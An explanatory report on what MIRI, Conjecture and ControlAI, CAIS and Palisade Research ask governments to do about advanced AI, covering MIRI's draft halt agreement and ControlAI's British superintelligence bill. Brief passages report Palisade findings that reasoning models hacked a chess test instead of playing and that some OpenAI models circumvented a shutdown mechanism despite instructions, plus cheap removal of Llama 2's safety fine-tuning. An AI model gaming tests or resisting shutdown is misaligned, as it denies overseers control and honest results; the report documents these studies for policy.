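# What MIRI, Conjecture and ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety and Palisade Research ask governments to do about advanced AI

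## The organizations and the parts of a policy demand

Since 2023 a handful of small organizations have pressed governments to restrict the development of advanced artificial intelligence. They work in AI safety, a field that studies how to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control as AI systems grow more capable. Most of them began with technical research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Palisade Research are based in Berkeley, California. Conjecture is a London company, and one of its three founders now runs the American work of ControlAI, a campaign group. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco, has a separate lobbying body, the CAIS Action Fund. All of them warn that AI could cause a global catastrophe, and several warn of human extinction. Their proposals to governments range from a worldwide halt to better security for computer chips.

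### Technical terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, software shows the model examples, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance so that it refuses dangerous requests. Nobody programs the resulting behaviour line by line, so engineers cannot learn what a model will do by reading its code.

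All this takes compute, the field's word for computing power. Researchers count it in FLOP, floating-point operations, each one a single piece of arithmetic such as adding two numbers. The size of a training run is a total:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds × share of top speed achieved

An Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of top speed perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Policy documents also measure a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, where two chips half as fast as an H100 count as one. FLOP measure the computation used to train a model and are only a rough guide to its abilities, because better methods get the same result with less computation.

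A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Because the frontier moves every few months, legislators who want a fixed test usually use a number of FLOP instead.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. In February 2025, Palisade Research found a small alignment failure when it instructed several models to win against a chess engine, and they pursued the goal as worded rather than as the researchers meant it. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview often hacked the test by default instead of outplaying the engine. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

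Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but campaigners do not all use the term that way. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which outlines its current campaign, sets a much higher threshold of "systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined". An amendment to a British cybersecurity bill, which a ControlAI supporter submitted by March 2026, describes superintelligent AI by its effects, as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. A system that was only very good at hacking might meet that description while falling far short of the other two definitions.

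### The organizations

MIRI is the oldest of these organizations. MIRI (2025), in its first fundraiser in six years, described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research meant to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. It announced a change of course in 2024. In its newsletter, MIRI explained that it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer, became chief executive. A commenter on MIRI (2024), the strategy update, doubted that staff hired for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could become policy advocates. The doubt had some basis, since MIRI was still looking for people with policy experience at the end of 2025.

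By then MIRI had two main teams. A communications team of about seven included Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had come out that year. A Technical Governance Team worked out how states might monitor computing power and what an international halt would look like. MIRI also continued a small amount of in-house alignment research. MIRI (2024) still called itself a "nonprofit research organization" after the shift. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that covered most of its governance work. A large part of MIRI's research is therefore now about policy, and the people doing it have already decided which policy the world needs.

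Conjecture was shorter-lived. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in March 2022 as a for-profit company, with money from technology investors including Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built language models and released them openly. The Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)* lists its first research directions as new ways of reasoning about large language models, the history and philosophy of alignment, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a network performs internally.

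In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and that autumn he campaigned with ControlAI for governments to impose a pause. In March 2026 he announced that the Conjecture project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised, as its US director. Leahy and Alfour set out ControlAI's policy line in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, published on its website.

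ControlAI had originally come from the same circle. Built In's *ControlAI*, a company profile, gives 2023 as the founding year, and ControlAI's *About Us* names Andrea Miotti as founder and chief executive. An unreviewed draft article on Wikipedia describes him as Conjecture's former head of strategy and governance. This fits the other evidence, but a draft is weak support for a job title. Conjecture, a company that did alignment research, and ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns, are separate organizations with several people in common. Anything Leahy asked of governments as head of Conjecture before March 2026 needs to be attributed separately from what ControlAI asks now.

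ControlAI drafts legislation, places stories in the media, makes videos and meets politicians. It is not a research organization and does not claim to be one. Its first large campaigns, in early 2024, were about deepfakes, and ControlAI says 64 UK legislators endorsed its proposal to ban them. It then took up superintelligence. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that a team of fewer than 15 people had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and that over 110 UK lawmakers supported its campaign. These are the group's own figures, and the lawmakers counted as supporters have backed a campaign but have not yet had to vote on a bill.

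Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. Of these organizations, it best fits the label "research organization". Its researchers have published work such as HarmBench, a test of how readily models comply with harmful requests, which Palisade later used to measure one of its own attacks. CAIS also runs projects to bring new people into the field and lends a cluster of chips to outside safety researchers. Its best-known publication is a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement, which proposed no policy. Mukherjee (2023) reported it for Reuters the day it was published, in *Top AI CEOs, experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*.

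CAIS Action Fund handles policy. It describes itself as a nonpartisan advocacy organization for policies that maintain US leadership in AI and protect against AI-related threats to national security. Its four priorities are US chip manufacturing, compute security, preventing malicious use, and American leadership of international cooperation on safe AI. None of the other groups puts national leadership first. The Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* page lists one person, the executive director Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff in Congress who worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. CAIS papers and the Action Fund's lobbying positions can be similar, but they come from separate bodies.

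Palisade Research has done its research for policymakers from the beginning. According to Impala's database of nonprofits, it was founded in 2023 and had an operating budget of about $1.5 million for 2024. Its executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, had helped build Anthropic's information security programme. In an early job advertisement, Palisade Research said that it made "concrete demonstrations of dangerous capabilities" to advise policymakers and the public. Its first publication, in October 2023, reported one such demonstration. For less than $200, its researchers removed the safety fine-tuning from Llama 2-Chat 13B, whose weights Meta had released, while keeping the model's general abilities.

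Palisade at first concentrated on misuse, including hacking and voice cloning. Since 2025 it has focused more on whether people can control AI agents, and in July of that year it reported that some OpenAI reasoning models had circumvented a shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. In the same period it added a head of policy in Washington. On its fundraising page, *Palisade Research*, it sought money to hire two to four research engineers and two or three science communicators, which reflects its mix of research and communication. It chooses its research questions with officials in mind, and it is likely to produce striking demonstrations more often than estimates of how frequently something happens.

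The organizations have close ties. Two people on Palisade Research's staff list used to work for MIRI, and Palisade's head of strategy did contract work for MIRI. Bourgon of MIRI and Leahy both testified at Canadian Parliament hearings on AI risk, which ControlAI says its work brought about. Agreement between MIRI and ControlAI is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organizations would be.

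Tax law also affects how each group argues for its policies in the United States. MIRI, CAIS and Palisade are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts, but lobbying on legislation can be only a limited part of the groups' work. A member of MIRI's communications team cited this status as a limit on what MIRI does in Washington, in reply to a question from Roko (2024) on the EA Forum. A charity's silence on a particular bill may therefore reflect legal advice rather than indifference. The CAIS Action Fund and ControlAI's American arm are 501(c)(4) organizations, which can lobby without such a limit but cannot offer donors the deduction. In Britain, ControlAI is a nonprofit company.

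### The five parts of a demand

"Regulate AI" is too vague to be a policy proposal. Comparing the organizations' proposals requires knowing what each would restrict, what triggers the restriction, where it applies, who enforces it, and what must be true before it ends. Canada's 1992 closure of the northern cod fishery, for example, had all five parts.

| Part | Question | The cod closure |
|---|---|---|
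| Restriction | What may people no longer do? | Fish commercially for northern cod |
| Trigger | What fact brings the restriction into play? | Scientific surveys that found a collapse in the spawning stock |
| Place | Where does it apply? | Canadian waters off Newfoundland and Labrador |
| Enforcer | Who checks, and who punishes? | The federal fisheries department |
| Exit condition | What must be true before it ends? | At first, simply that two years had passed |

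Two of these parts caused problems. Some of the cod lived beyond Canada's 200-mile limit, where foreign fleets could catch them. The stock also did not recover in two years, so the government replaced the date with a judgement about the health of the fish and kept the commercial fishery shut until 2024. It reopened the fishery after government scientists had revised their assessment method and the level below which they considered the stock critical. The people who define how an exit condition is measured therefore have a large say in when the restriction ends.

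The same questions apply to AI, where the trigger is often a FLOP threshold, a safety test result or a legal definition of superintelligence. In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation that, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), would permanently ban superintelligence, and he renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI development. Unlike a permanent ban, a pause needs an exit condition, because without one it would in effect be permanent.

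### How much weight each document carries

The organizations publish their demands in documents of very different standing. MIRI's proposal for an international halt is a draft treaty that no government has adopted. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes it as preliminary, a starting point from people who "aren't policy experts" and may have made foolish mistakes. MIRI wrote it because members of Congress, among others, had asked what concrete legislation would help, and designed it for a world whose leaders have already accepted the danger. The draft is good evidence of the kind of agreement MIRI wants and the mechanisms it thinks such an agreement needs, but it would be unfair to hold MIRI to every number in it.

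A bill is more exact, because courts would have to apply its wording if it became law. It also belongs to the legislator who introduces it, who may have accepted only some of an advocate's text. An organization that supports a bill prefers it to the present law, but might have written it differently. Some advocates also draft bills themselves. ControlAI says it has written them for Britain and the United States and has presented one to the UK Prime Minister's office. Until a legislator introduces such a draft, it has no more legal standing than MIRI's treaty, but it is a better guide than a slogan to what the group would put into law.

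An organization that makes a submission to a government agency is answering a question somebody else chose. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that developers of advanced models and large computing clusters report to it, and in October Palisade replied that the requirements should be stronger. Palisade published the comment under its own name, so it counts as the organization's position. The comment shows that Palisade wanted the government to have more information, but not whether it would have preferred a licence or a ban. American tax law doesn't count such comments as lobbying, because they concern an agency's rule rather than a bill, so charities can file them freely.

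Posts by staff need the most care. The reply to Roko is a useful source on what MIRI was doing in 2024, but it would be a poor source for a new MIRI position. Leahy signed the 2023 pause letter as an individual, but he and Alfour wrote their article as "we" on behalf of ControlAI, which published it on its own site. Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote the sentence saying that any superintelligence built with present techniques would kill everyone. MIRI quoted it in its 2025 appeal to explain its work, and also wrote there in its own voice that the default outcome of developing superintelligence is lethal, so the warning is MIRI's position too.

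## A verified international halt to frontier AI development

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has turned that warning into a legal text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop general AI capability from advancing anywhere in the world, for decades if necessary. Published in November, it revises the draft treaty that accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book two months earlier. It has fifteen articles, each with notes and historical precedents. Like the earlier draft, it is only a starting point. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, presents the agreement article by article in MIRI's own name.

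The drafters share MIRI's expectation of catastrophe, but their case for a halt does not depend on it. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify one, because governments already impose strict rules to avoid far smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power.

### Two governments in charge

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but other countries did not, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. The agreement therefore starts with the United States and China and eventually has to include every other country.

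The two governments are the founding and initially the only members of an Executive Council, which sets policy and the budget, approves inspections and amends the agreement, always by consensus. Below the Council, a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) keeps the chip registers, coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the technical limits. Either government can veto the CTB's actions. The CTB's director-general can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

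Other countries can join, and the drafters hope that nearly all will, but those that do would have little say. The Council need not adopt amendments they recommend, while any amendment that the United States and China agree on takes effect for every member. These two countries also control permission to train AI. A French company that wanted to train a mid-sized model in Paris would have to show the CTB its code and data, then get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on the premises, either of whom could refuse. The drafters prefer a small council because it can react quickly, and they leave room for other powerful states to join it. In return for joining the agreement, France would get legal access to AI chips, which members would normally refuse to sell to countries outside it.

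Taiwan poses a special difficulty because its company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips and its diplomatic status is disputed. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement that covers Taiwan's nuclear activities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

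### Finding the chips and watching them

Software is easy to copy and hide, so the monitoring focuses on hardware. Frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

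Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must find and list every chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, and bring it into a declared site. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned, under monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. After that, a state must give 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the CTB certifies its destruction. The CTB also tracks new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory it cannot monitor must stop making them.

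Governments would look for clusters by checking sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and by interviewing technicians. Large clusters are easier to find, because a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, while fifty chips fit in a couple of racks. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect the smallest to take until the second year. That schedule is more realistic than the 120-day deadline in the articles, but it misses the deadline by more than a year. Smuggling leaves gaps in sales records, and the drafters think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

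Once the chips are in known places, inspectors have to distinguish running an existing model, which is legal, from training a new one, which mostly is not. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one. Inspectors could therefore fit slow network connections that let the chips run models but not train them at scale. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of an operator's declared jobs to check that the declarations were true. If inspectors cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off. Militaries and intelligence agencies would get less intrusive checks on their data centres, which makes the agreement easier to sign but also makes cheating easier.

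### Inspections, force and withdrawal

A member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of an undeclared location. If the Council agrees, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year, and both it and the accuser must approve the inspectors.

The Council acts by consensus, so an inspection of an American or Chinese site needs the consent of the government under suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the source of the idea, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The Council would also seem to need consensus to find that one of its own members had broken the agreement.

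The United States and China would rely instead on their own intelligence services. Each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or hide its activities from them, and the CTB would have to give both governments everything it learns. Whistleblowers could reveal some of what this monitoring misses. Members would have to offer them asylum, protect their families and treat any contract that would silence them as void. The drafters hope that people working on a secret project would fear the result.

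The agreement allows force as a last resort. A state with credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is breaking the limits to that end may take "protective actions". Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the facility. It must publicly announce what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or impose regime change. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but states don't need its permission beforehand. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a separate deterrence proposal, also relies on sabotage but needs no treaty.

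Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case strong states attacked a much weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. The threat might well deter a third country from building a secret data centre, but it is much less believable between the United States and China. The legal basis is also uncertain, since a country that never joined the agreement has not accepted its terms. The drafters appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree about whether that right allows force against an attack that has not begun.

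A member may leave on twelve months' notice. During that year it must hand over its larger clusters and chip-making machines to Council-approved control, or disable them, and it remains subject to protective actions afterwards. The drafters found no past treaty with a withdrawal clause that goes this far. They had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear bomb.

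### Why this is a halt

Article I alone would ban superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The other articles go much further. They prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit by then. Nobody thinks DeepSeek-V3 could destroy humanity, yet a company that trained a new model on that scale without authorization would break the agreement. It would also be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever its intentions.

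The drafters say they would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it, but they chose computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They also want development to stop well before it becomes dangerous, and in particular before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, since such a system might improve itself faster than governments could respond.

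People could go on using existing models, including those whose weights are already public, but could not retrain them on a large scale. They could train small models freely and mid-sized ones with permission. The CTB could also authorize larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety testing.

| Part | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Restriction | No large training runs, no unmonitored chip clusters, no research that advances general AI |
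| Trigger | The size of a training run or cluster, or the CTB's classification of a research project |
| Place | All members' territory, with export controls and the threat of force beyond it |
| Enforcer | National governments, with the CTB coordinating and the United States and China each checking independently |
| Exit condition | None in the articles, which have unlimited duration; the Council can amend them by consensus |

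The commentary suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, though none would bind the Council. They include several years of success in the alignment field, agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power.

### The restriction on research

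Limits on computation alone would not stop AI capabilities from advancing, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes the largest permitted training run would need a hundredth as much computation in a little over four years, and anyone may do a run that small without telling the authorities. The CTB could keep lowering its limits, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters doubt is possible and think would be wrong to try.

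Progress also comes in jumps, with little warning. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own. A future approach unlike today's neural networks might need few specialized chips, in which case controlling them would achieve little.

Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research. Two concern training methods: those that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the computation needed, and those that avoid monitored sites or the limits on computation. The other two are advances in making AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Efficient chips are included because they use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre harder to spot. The CTB's research division sorts projects into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned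 research, which they must prevent. No state may fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains legal.

Article VIII would be hard to apply because nobody can reliably tell in advance which research is general. Google researchers presented the transformer in 2017 as an improvement in machine translation. Officials would have had to recognize one of the decade's most important advances in general AI from a paper on translating English into German and French. Allowing such work would defeat the restriction's main purpose, but banning everything that might turn out to be general would leave little research on neural networks legal. The article lets a committee decide case by case, and one of the drafters has conceded that the team does not yet have good answers about the details.

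The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, thought of it, unless the government released it. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret". It might have reached the Supreme Court after the government tried in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case, so it remains unclear whether the doctrine is compatible with the First Amendment. The comparison with AI is also limited because the American government had built the bomb itself and employed most of the people who understood it, whereas companies and universities developed modern AI and published much of it.

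The other examples are mixed. The United States classed strong cryptography as a munition until 1996 and then largely gave up controlling it, which suggests that states would struggle to contain useful mathematics for decades. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA, but the agreement was voluntary and covered only specific dangers. A centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. This is probably the most useful model, because a halt would put many AI researchers out of a job. Scher and colleagues say their precedents show that such measures are possible, but not that they would work for AI.

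Each country would need an agency that knows who the relevant researchers are and can punish violations. The drafters expect severe penalties, and in a footnote they suggest that governments consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Monitoring is easier for the largest projects, because about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and perhaps only hundreds are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The drafters admit that a few people with ordinary computers, working on some other approach to AI, could escape notice.

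They write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they include the ban only because capability would otherwise keep rising. That argument is sound if the halt has to last for decades, but much weaker if it is short. Over two years, the computation needed to reach a given capability would fall about ninefold at the estimated rate, and the CTB could probably make up for that by lowering its limits. Someone who expects alignment to take only a few years could therefore accept the controls on chips and reject most of Article VIII.

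### Changes from the earlier proposals

The draft treaty that accompanied the book set the same limits on training but gave a new world agency the power to enforce them.

| | Draft treaty | Agreement of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, mostly voting by majority | At first only the United States and China, deciding by consensus |
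| Main verifier | An international agency | National governments, with the CTB coordinating |
| Mid-sized training runs | Silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors; only techniques on an approved list |
| Restricted research | Any improvement in the ability or efficiency of frontier AI; all AI research outside machine learning | Research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
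| Monitoring of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |

The agreement requires less of the great powers and of scientists. MIRI had already acknowledged, in its notes to the treaty, that governments might not trust a central agency, and had mentioned a bilateral arrangement as an alternative. But the agreement gives the two strongest countries nearly all the authority, and it drops the majority votes that could have sent inspectors into either of them.

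In May 2025, a MIRI research agenda called for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development, with an international halt to follow at some later point. The November agreement describes what would happen after those means were used.

### How governments might get there

Scher and colleagues describe one possible route in six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In the first stage, the United States and China promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips at home. In the second, they set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems every year and warn each other of major training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The agreement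 takes effect in the fourth stage, and other countries join. The world spends the fifth stage solving alignment and the other problems that stand in the way, and in the sixth it builds superintelligence safely.

So MIRI's halt is a very long delay, not a permanent ban. The scenario also softens MIRI's earlier position on smaller steps that let AI research continue for the time being. In a note to the draft treaty, MIRI advised against such steps because it thought the situation was already out of hand. It now accepts them because they are all that governments might agree to. The scenario lists some that could begin at once, including locating AI chips, developing monitoring devices for them, and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing.

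Most of the political difficulty is in moving from the second stage to the third. A government can give notice of a training run and still go ahead with it, but in the third stage it must forbid its own companies' main business. The slow approach also conflicts with the drafters' argument for urgency, because more chips spread and training methods improve during each year spent building confidence.

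By their account, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, repeated that the political will did not yet exist. MIRI replies that many policies lack support until shortly before governments adopt them, and that a near miss, public pressure or better-informed politicians could change things quickly. This has happened with some policies, but many unpopular ones stay unpopular. The stronger argument is that verification takes years to develop, so a government that suddenly wanted a halt could not have one unless somebody had already prepared for it.

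### Objections

Much of the criticism comes from people who also think AI could be catastrophic. Many of them prefer a "controlled takeoff", in which governments bring AI development under their control and then let it continue slowly.

Critics complain that the agreement has no exit plan. Its defenders answer that the Council can relax the limits once researchers produce convincing safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a particular system is safe, and that anything more specific now would be guesswork. The Council would make the decision, but two rivals would have to agree to it, and either could prolong the halt for fear that the other would gain more from ending it. Canada did not have this problem when it reopened its cod fishery, because one government judged the state of the fish.

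Critics also fear that a halt would delay the alignment research that any exit from it depends on. Researchers learn about alignment by experimenting on capable models, and more capable ones might do part of the research themselves. The agreement allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and a team that needed more computing power could apply for it. Scher and colleagues argue against counting on AI to do the research, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to rely on. The two sides disagree about whether there is a range in between, where AI can do serious alignment research and people can still control it. A halt would give up very little alignment research by AI unless such a range exists.

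Others doubt that any such regime would survive for decades. Some supporters of a controlled takeoff have run war games of similar agreements, and the agreements often collapsed. The drafters concede that theirs might fail because of a country outside it or a secret state project inside a member country. They also concede that leaders might one day have to choose between waiting for a rival's hidden project to succeed and building superintelligence themselves. They say governments should prepare for a halt that lasts decades, though it need not last that long. A shorter pause, of five years for example, might reduce the risk substantially.

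The drafters' explanation of why a superpower would sign an agreement that is so hard to leave assumes that some leaders already fear superintelligence and will act against countries that pursue it. Countries that join would then get access to chips, and those that stay out would face sanctions or worse. This explains why smaller countries might follow, but not why the first two would begin, except that both would have to be convinced of the danger at the same time. One of the drafters has said that he has little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms, and the team expects governments to rewrite them.

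Central control of chips and lists of researchers would also be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because a company that succeeded in aligning a superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. But they compare a halt with an unrestricted race, and a reader worried about state power might prefer a narrower law that banned superintelligence without keeping files on scientists.

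A last group of critics thinks the agreement is too lenient. Because the chips survive, a government that broke its word could start a large training run very quickly. If the world destroyed the chips and closed the factories, it might need ten years or more to rebuild them. The drafters decided that the benefits of running existing AI justified the risk, provided monitoring works. That judgement depends on existing models being too weak to do much AI research, which the drafters thought was true in August 2025. Once models can do such research, inspectors have to check what people use the models for as well as whether anyone is training new ones. The drafters do not know how hard that would be, and warn that it might become impossible with more capable models.

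## A legal ban on superintelligence

ControlAI wants a narrower law that would make building superintelligence a crime and leave other AI development legal. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, started in 2023 by proposing a single world laboratory and a limit on the size of everyone else's models. The bill that a British MP introduced in September 2026 contains neither proposal.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

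*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) was the first detailed version of the proposed ban. Miotti wrote it for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, and signed it as a member of both ControlAI and Conjecture. It proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organization in the world allowed to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Scientists from all the member countries would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. Nobody else could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit MIRI chose two years later for its own agreement. Companies training models somewhat below that limit would have to convince a regulator that their models were safe, and those far below it could carry on as before.

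The plan also included a "kill switch", meaning the staff, contacts and legal powers that officials would need to stop a training run or withdraw a model quickly. Miotti wanted governments to hold regular drills, such as having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

The MAGIC plan called for a monopoly rather than a ban, since MAGIC could build a powerful system once its researchers and world leaders had convincing evidence that they could do so safely. The plan also needed no legal definition of superintelligence, because Miotti's rule depended on the size of a training run, which an inspector can calculate. He treated AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence as several names for what the leading companies were trying to build. He expected one major country to impose the cap first, which none did, and then propose a treaty that most of the AI powers would sign within a year of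 the summit.

A year later, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) set out a longer plan in three phases. Countries would first pass laws strong enough to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under competition between rival states. Finally, scientists would work out how to build very powerful AI that stays under human control. Like MAGIC, the plan ended with advanced AI.

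A critique by the blogger starship006 (2024) lists the opening phase's four conditions. Nobody could build AIs that improve other AIs, AIs able to break out of the environment they run in, or "unbounded" AIs, roughly those whose abilities the developer cannot limit in advance. Every system's general intelligence also had to stay below the superhuman level. The blogger tentatively thought that the conditions had serious drawbacks and that the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular. Programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code, and a literal reading of the rule against AIs that improve AIs would forbid that. A workable law has to separate this kind of help from research that AI does largely by itself.

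ControlAI then turned the opening phase into policies that one country could adopt alone. Under these policies, a government would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit precursors such as automated AI research and hacking. It would also license advanced AI development and require companies to show, before running a model, that the model would not use forbidden capabilities. The British bill contains the ban and the rules on precursors, but does not require licences or advance proof that a model is safe.

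### The British bill

ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Its web page *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the bill as a first step towards an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The full text in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* predates the introduction and still has some faulty cross-references. When Sobel introduced the bill, Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, quoted the same definition of superintelligence in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, except that one plural noun had become singular.

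Under that definition, a system is superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It is a crime to develop such a system or help develop one, whether on purpose or recklessly, and to deliberately deploy or operate one. Good intentions and compliance with an industry safety code are not defences.

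A person who broke the ban could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the model's weights, training data and hardware to be destroyed. The ban would also bind the Crown, so the British army could not build a superintelligence either.

| Part | ControlAI's draft for Britain |
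|---|---|
| Restriction | No developing, deploying or operating superintelligence; no automated AI research without human approval; compulsory precautions against four dangerous skills |
| Trigger | A system's ability to defeat the authorities or, for precursors, its skills and autonomy |
| Place | The United Kingdom, including projects with a substantial part of their work there |
| Enforcer | The Home Secretary, inspectors and the criminal courts |
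| Exit condition | None; Parliament would have to repeal or amend the law |

The rule on where the work happens would matter a great deal to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. If its London researchers designed a model and trained it on computers in Texas, a court could well find that a substantial part of the work had happened in Britain. The company could avoid the law by moving the researchers abroad too. OpenAI, working in California, would not commit an offence.

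The draft therefore requires the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. Ministers would also have to plan how the state would keep functioning if someone developed a superintelligence anywhere in the world, and rehearse the plan twice a year in a version of the 2023 drills.

### Banning something that does not exist yet

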